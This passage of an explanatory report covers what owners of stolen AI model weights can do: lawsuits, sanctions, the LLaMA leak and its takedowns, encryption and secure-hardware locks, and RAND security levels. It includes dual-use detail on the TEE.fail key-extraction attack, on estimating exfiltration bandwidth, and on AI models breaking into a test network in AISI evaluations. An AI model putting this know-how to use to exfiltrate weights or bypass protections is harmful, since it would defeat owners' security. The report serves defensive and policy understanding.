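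The owner must usually survive a motion to dismiss first, which means alleging specific facts that make the claim plausible. After the February ruling, xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate further. Lin refused because xAI should have investigated sufficiently before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). A query fingerprint that is too weak to win a trial could therefore still make a complaint plausible enough to reach discovery, if combined with evidence that the defendant had access to the weights.

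The owner may also have to describe the secret before discovery. California's trade-secret law requires a reasonably specific description at that stage, but in *Quintara v. Ruifeng* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the federal act does not. For weights, a file hash and a description of the model should do much to satisfy either law.

A dishonest defendant might hand over a different model from the one its service used. To check for this, an examiner could run the disclosed weights on prompts the owner sent to the service before suing, and compare the results with the recorded replies. The comparison works best if the service also reported token probabilities. The owner should keep dated records of those exchanges, since the defendant can replace the model at any time.

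**If the defendant has deleted the model**, the judge can order measures to make up for the lost evidence, but only if the defendant had a duty to keep the model and did not take reasonable steps to do so. The judge can order the most severe measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the file would have hurt the defendant's case, only after finding that the defendant meant to keep the owner from using it as evidence. The duty begins once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. A letter threatening to sue can create that duty, but it also alerts a thief, who may then start deleting evidence. Backups and a cloud provider's records may survive the deletion.

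**If the defendant is abroad**, the owner must show that a US court has authority over them. The trade-secret act can apply to conduct in other countries if somebody committed an act in the United States that furthered the theft. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court applied it to a Chinese company's foreign sales because the company had promoted the products at US trade shows. Discovery is harder when the evidence is in China, because the country's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored there to foreign courts without official approval. The court can enter judgment against a defendant who never appears, but the owner will not have inspected the weights.

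**If the thief is unknown**, the owner can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to demand records from the platform that hosts the model. Those records might identify a person, or they might contain only a disposable email address.

### The legal status of distillation

No US statute makes distillation itself illegal, so an owner has to base a claim on how the distiller obtained the model's replies.

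Breach of contract is the most direct claim, because AI companies' terms commonly forbid using replies to train competing models. The owner must show that the defendant accepted those terms, which is difficult if the requests came through resellers. Federal copyright law may also override some contract claims, and a California federal court rejected part of X's case against the data-collection company Bright Data on this basis in 2024. A copyright claim is weaker, because replies generated by a model may have no human author, and AI companies' terms often give customers any rights in them.

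A trade-secret claim would depend on whether mass querying counts as reverse engineering or as improper means. The federal act defines improper means to include misrepresentation, so fraudulent accounts strengthen the owner's case. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The same reasoning might apply to collecting millions of chatbot replies, although the insurance quotes came from an existing secret database and a distiller's training set is new.

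The owner would then have to show that the replies contributed to the rival model, and how much. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese article on the US response to distillation, identifies this requirement as a weakness of trade-secret law and says computer-misuse law is hard to enforce against people overseas.

### Bills and sanctions in 2026

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use export controls and sanctions to discourage distillation by foreign companies. Huxiu reported in July that the House of Representatives had passed it. It was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen urged the federal government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). A separate bipartisan bill would direct NIST to develop guidance on countering distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).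 The guidance might help companies detect a distillation campaign, but would not by itself give them a new legal claim.

The government can also act without a lawsuit. On 19 October, it sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). One was Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported that the venture capital firm MiraclePlus had given it seed funding in return for a stake. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions malicious, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

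Those sanctions followed a criminal conviction for taking documents. The government has been slower to act against the companies it accuses of distillation. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, it had still not listed any Chinese developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

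## Can a stolen model be recovered, deleted or shut down?

"Recovering" a stolen model is a misleading term, because the owner still has the original file and has lost only the power to decide who else can run it. If the thief hands over one copy and keeps another, the owner is no better off. In practice, an owner can hope to get known copies deleted and to make the people running the model stop or pay for having used it.

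### The size of a copy

A model with N weights of b bits each takes up N × b/8 bytes. For a trillion weights, that is 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Either version would fit on a portable drive small enough for a pocket. Copying them over a network takes longer, but not long:

| Connection speed | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
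| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |

Many homes and offices have gigabit connections. Real files are slightly larger than the formula gives, because quantised formats also store the scale factors that groups of weights share. Hugging Face's *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF* lists an 8-bit copy of a 65-billion-weight model at 64.60 GB. GB appears to mean 2³⁰ bytes here, which would make the file about 6% larger than one byte per weight.

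### Proof that a copy is gone

An examiner can prove that one particular disk no longer contains the weights. If the disk holds exactly two terabytes, the examiner can fill it with two terabytes of random data and then check that all of it is there. Random data can't be compressed, so the disk has no room for anything else.

Checking one disk doesn't rule out a copy on another. To show that no copy exists, the examiner would have to check every device that the thief, or anyone the thief shared the file with, might have used. An encrypted copy also looks like random data, so the examiner could check the right disk and still not recognize the model.

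The chance of complete deletion falls quickly as more people get the file. If 20 people have copies and each has a 95% chance of deleting theirs, the chance that all 20 do is about 36%. Anyone who keeps a copy can supply the others again.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers it approved. On 3 March somebody posted a BitTorrent link to them on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Cox reports in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that Meta did not deny the leak. The file circulated under its own name, so nobody had to identify it, and the only problem was removing it.

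The programmer shawwn reported in *llama-dl* that the leaked files included a private download link, which Meta had apparently sent to the leaker. Meta could have used the link to identify whose copy had leaked, as it could with a planted mark. The link was also much faster than BitTorrent. Shawwn used it to download all four sizes of the model, 235 gigabytes in total, in 19 minutes and 21 seconds, then published a script so others could do the same. Meta disabled the link, but within an hour and a quarter of reporting that, shawwn had put the weights on a commercial storage service and changed the script to download them from there.

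Meta then sent takedown notices. Hugging Face removed copies of the weights after a request on 6 March. Two weeks later, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about shawwn's repository, which contained the script but not the weights. Meta stated that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

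GitHub soon restored the material, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, after the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect it. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* explains that the site puts material back 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice unless the complainant sues. Meta would have had to sue over an unsettled legal question to keep a short script offline, and it appears not to have done so.

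The weights also returned to Hugging Face. On 4 April, four weeks after Meta's request to the site, huggyllama opened a repository for the largest version, *llama-65b* (huggyllama, 2023), and asked people to use it only if Meta had already given them access. The page at one point showed 1,972 downloads in the previous month, but not how many of those users had Meta's permission. The repository was still online around late 2025.

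In a letter to Meta in June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote that the first Llama model was available to "anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", and asked what takedown notices and similar letters the company had sent. A month later, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, which left it with little reason to keep pursuing copies of the older model. A company with a valuable secret model would probably pursue copies harder and might get them removed from the main hosting sites, but it still couldn't remove those on people's own computers.

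File-sharing has since become better organised. Pirate Face, a site for openly released models, advertises BitTorrent links that "can never be taken down", although a link stops working if nobody online has the complete file. But a leading company's stolen model would probably attract enough interest for somebody to keep sharing it.

### What each remedy can reach

The power of a legal order depends largely on who has the copy:

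| Remedy | Company with US customers and assets | Anonymous group | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Strong, because disobedience is expensive | Weak until somebody identifies a member | Almost none |
| Seizure order | Can remove particular disks | Works only on equipment that someone has located | None outside the US |
| Takedown notice | Removes public copies but not internal ones | Removes public copies until someone reposts them | None on private copies |
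| Order to destroy the model | Managers must delete it and answer for any lies | Nobody to carry it out | Nobody to carry it out |
| Sanctions and export controls | Can cut a foreign company off from US banks and suppliers | Little effect on people with no known accounts | Make money and chips harder to get |

**Injunctions.** Once an owner has shown that a company is running a stolen model, a judge can order the company to stop using it, delete its copies or let an outside expert inspect its servers. The judge may grant a temporary order within days, long before a trial. An injunction binds the company's employees and anyone else who knowingly helps it disobey, which could include a cloud provider that has seen the order. Judges can fine a company for every day it disobeys, and many employees would know if it did.

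A company with assets can also pay compensation, up to three times the owner's loss if it took the secret deliberately and maliciously. This is one reason AI companies are filing more trade-secret suits. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August 2026 Apple said it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its confidential information when they left for OpenAI. Whether or not Apple is right, a US court can reach OpenAI's offices, staff and revenue.

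**Seizure orders.** The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets a federal judge send officers to seize property without warning the person who has it. Congress reserved this for extraordinary circumstances. The owner must show, among other things, that the person would evade an ordinary injunction and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The application must describe what to seize and, as far as possible, where it is. The court normally hears both sides within seven days of the order.

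A New York court used this power in *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016), a dispute over a firm's contact lists. The court ordered US marshals to copy the lists from a former employee's computer and then delete the originals. The same procedure would suit a case in which an engineer keeps stolen weights on a disk at home. It would be much less useful against an online service that runs the model on rented machines in several countries.

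**Takedown notices.** Hosting companies usually act on copyright notices quickly because doing so protects them from legal liability for what their users upload. They do not decide whether the copyright claim is valid. If the weights turn out not to be protected by copyright, the owner would have to rely on the host's own rules or obtain a court order. Removal at least makes the model harder for casual users to find.

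**Orders to destroy models.** The main US precedents come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, and concern misused data rather than stolen models. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel trace them to a 2019 order requiring Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy algorithms derived from improperly collected personal information. The FTC later accused the photo app Everalbum of using customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. The settlement gave the company 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data.

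Everalbum reported in January 2022 that it had destroyed the algorithms covered by its FTC order. The law firm Mintz (2024) takes the report to show that FTC orders lead to the destruction of algorithms, but it was the company's own account. A later settlement required the diet company WW and its app Kurbo to destroy models built with children's data and submit a sworn statement that they had done so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). An executive who lied in such a statement would risk prosecution for perjury, which is a strong incentive to delete the model but not technical proof of deletion.

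The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid extended the deletion requirement to third parties, as *FTC's Rite Aid Order* explains. An owner can't make the FTC bring a case over a stolen model, but could ask a court for similar terms. The phrase "in whole or in part" would be particularly useful because it would cover fine-tuned and merged derivatives as well as exact copies.

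**Sanctions and export controls.** In October 2026, the US sanctioned companies connected with Linwei Ding. The sanctions freeze any property the companies have in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. Export controls can stop a company from buying advanced chips. Both measures can make a stolen model less profitable to run, but neither deletes it.

In January 2025 the US government announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but in May it said it would rescind them. Such controls restrict what a model's owner may send abroad. They are unlikely to deter a hacker who steals the weights, because the theft is already illegal.

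Foreign states are the hardest to act against because they are usually immune from lawsuits in US courts. An intelligence agency that uses a stolen model also has no customers, so it can't be pressured by the threat of losing business.

### Locks that work after a theft

An owner who can't delete a stolen copy may still be able to make it useless, but only by preparing before the theft. Ordinary weights are just numbers, so the owner can't switch them off once somebody else has them.

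**Encrypting the weights** is the simplest protection. A thief who copies an encrypted file without its key can't run the model. Encryption of stored files is a mature technology, and the method itself is extremely unlikely to fail. But it protects a lost disk much better than a running server, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. An intruder who controls that computer can copy the weights from its memory or steal the key.

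**Secure hardware** tries to close this gap by releasing the key only to approved machines. A typical system works as follows:

1. A protected part of the machine computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The owner's key server checks the signature and confirms that the hash is on its list of approved software.
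4. The server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected part of the machine can read, and the weights stay encrypted everywhere else.

If a thief moves the encrypted file to another machine, the key server will not release the key. The owner can also stop sending keys to an approved machine if it is stolen. This is the closest thing to a remote shutdown, although a machine that already has the key may keep running until it restarts.

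The system fails if the approved software has a flaw that lets an intruder extract the weights, or if an insider can add software to the approved list. It also fails if an attacker can extract the chip's secret keys. Nvidia has sold AI chips with this kind of protection for several years, and cloud companies rent them out. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a processor and its memory. It extracted secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors and undermined Nvidia's protection too. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so a remote hacker couldn't carry it out, but a dishonest data-centre employee might.

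**Tying a model to particular chips** is a stricter version of the same idea. The owner could scramble the order of the hidden units in one matrix but not in the others, so that the model produced nonsense. The correct order would be built into the chip, and the stolen weights would be useless on other hardware unless the thief worked it out.

A thief may be able to undo this kind of lock, since researchers can already match up hidden units that someone has shuffled. A thief might also repair the model with a modest amount of further training. The method is far less mature than ordinary encryption, and much of the research has used small models, such as image classifiers. For a large AI company, the lock would also make it harder to replace broken chips or move a model between data centres.

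**Monitoring large computing clusters** might show who was using stolen weights, though it wouldn't lock them. Cloud companies could check customers' identities and report unusually large jobs, and chips could report their approximate location. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate where its chips were. Identity and location checks don't show which model a chip is running. For that, the machine would have to provide something like the signed software report described above.

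The size of a cluster also doesn't reliably show whether someone is running a stolen model. A 4-bit copy of a model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes of memory, plus some working space. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to run the model for a small group. Monitoring aimed at clusters of thousands of chips would miss that server, but would have a better chance of catching a thief who trained the model much further or served millions of customers. As with the other measures, governments and manufacturers would have to set up this monitoring in advance, because chips already in private hands may have no way to report how they are used.

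### Keeping the weights from leaving

Since so little works after a theft, an owner's best chance is to prevent it. The 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels that many later discussions use. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professionals who make a limited effort, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority operations.

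Reaching RAND's upper levels depends partly on keeping fewer copies of the weights. A speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres, said some AI developers still had weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become less common. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since begun to turn RAND's top level into detailed requirements for AI data centres. Assessments reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or below in December 2026, still far short of those requirements.

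RAND later extended its security levels to the techniques used to build models. It considers these techniques much harder to contain than weights, which a company can lock in a few data centres, because the techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

Attackers are meanwhile getting better tools. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a test in which AI models tried to break into a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), experts had reviewed the network's security design and nobody had deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median cost was $168. In April, the first model to complete an easier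 32-step AISI test had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

The December test was easier than a real theft in some ways. No staff were actively defending the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute had turned off the safeguards that restrict public versions. Another evaluator, Irregular, found clearer limits in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for an earlier OpenAI model, but neither model solved any in the highest category. Still, at a few hundred dollars per attack, a thief can afford to try many times against many companies.

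The large size of a model's weights makes them slow to steal over a network if the owner limits outgoing traffic. Suppose a company limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold its weights to 10 megabits per second. The machines could still send about 300 chatbot replies per second, at 4 kilobytes each, but an intruder would need more than nine days to send out an 8-bit copy of a trillion-weight model. An intruder could halve that time by first quantising the model to 4 bits, so the company would have to notice the unusual traffic within four or five days. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind.
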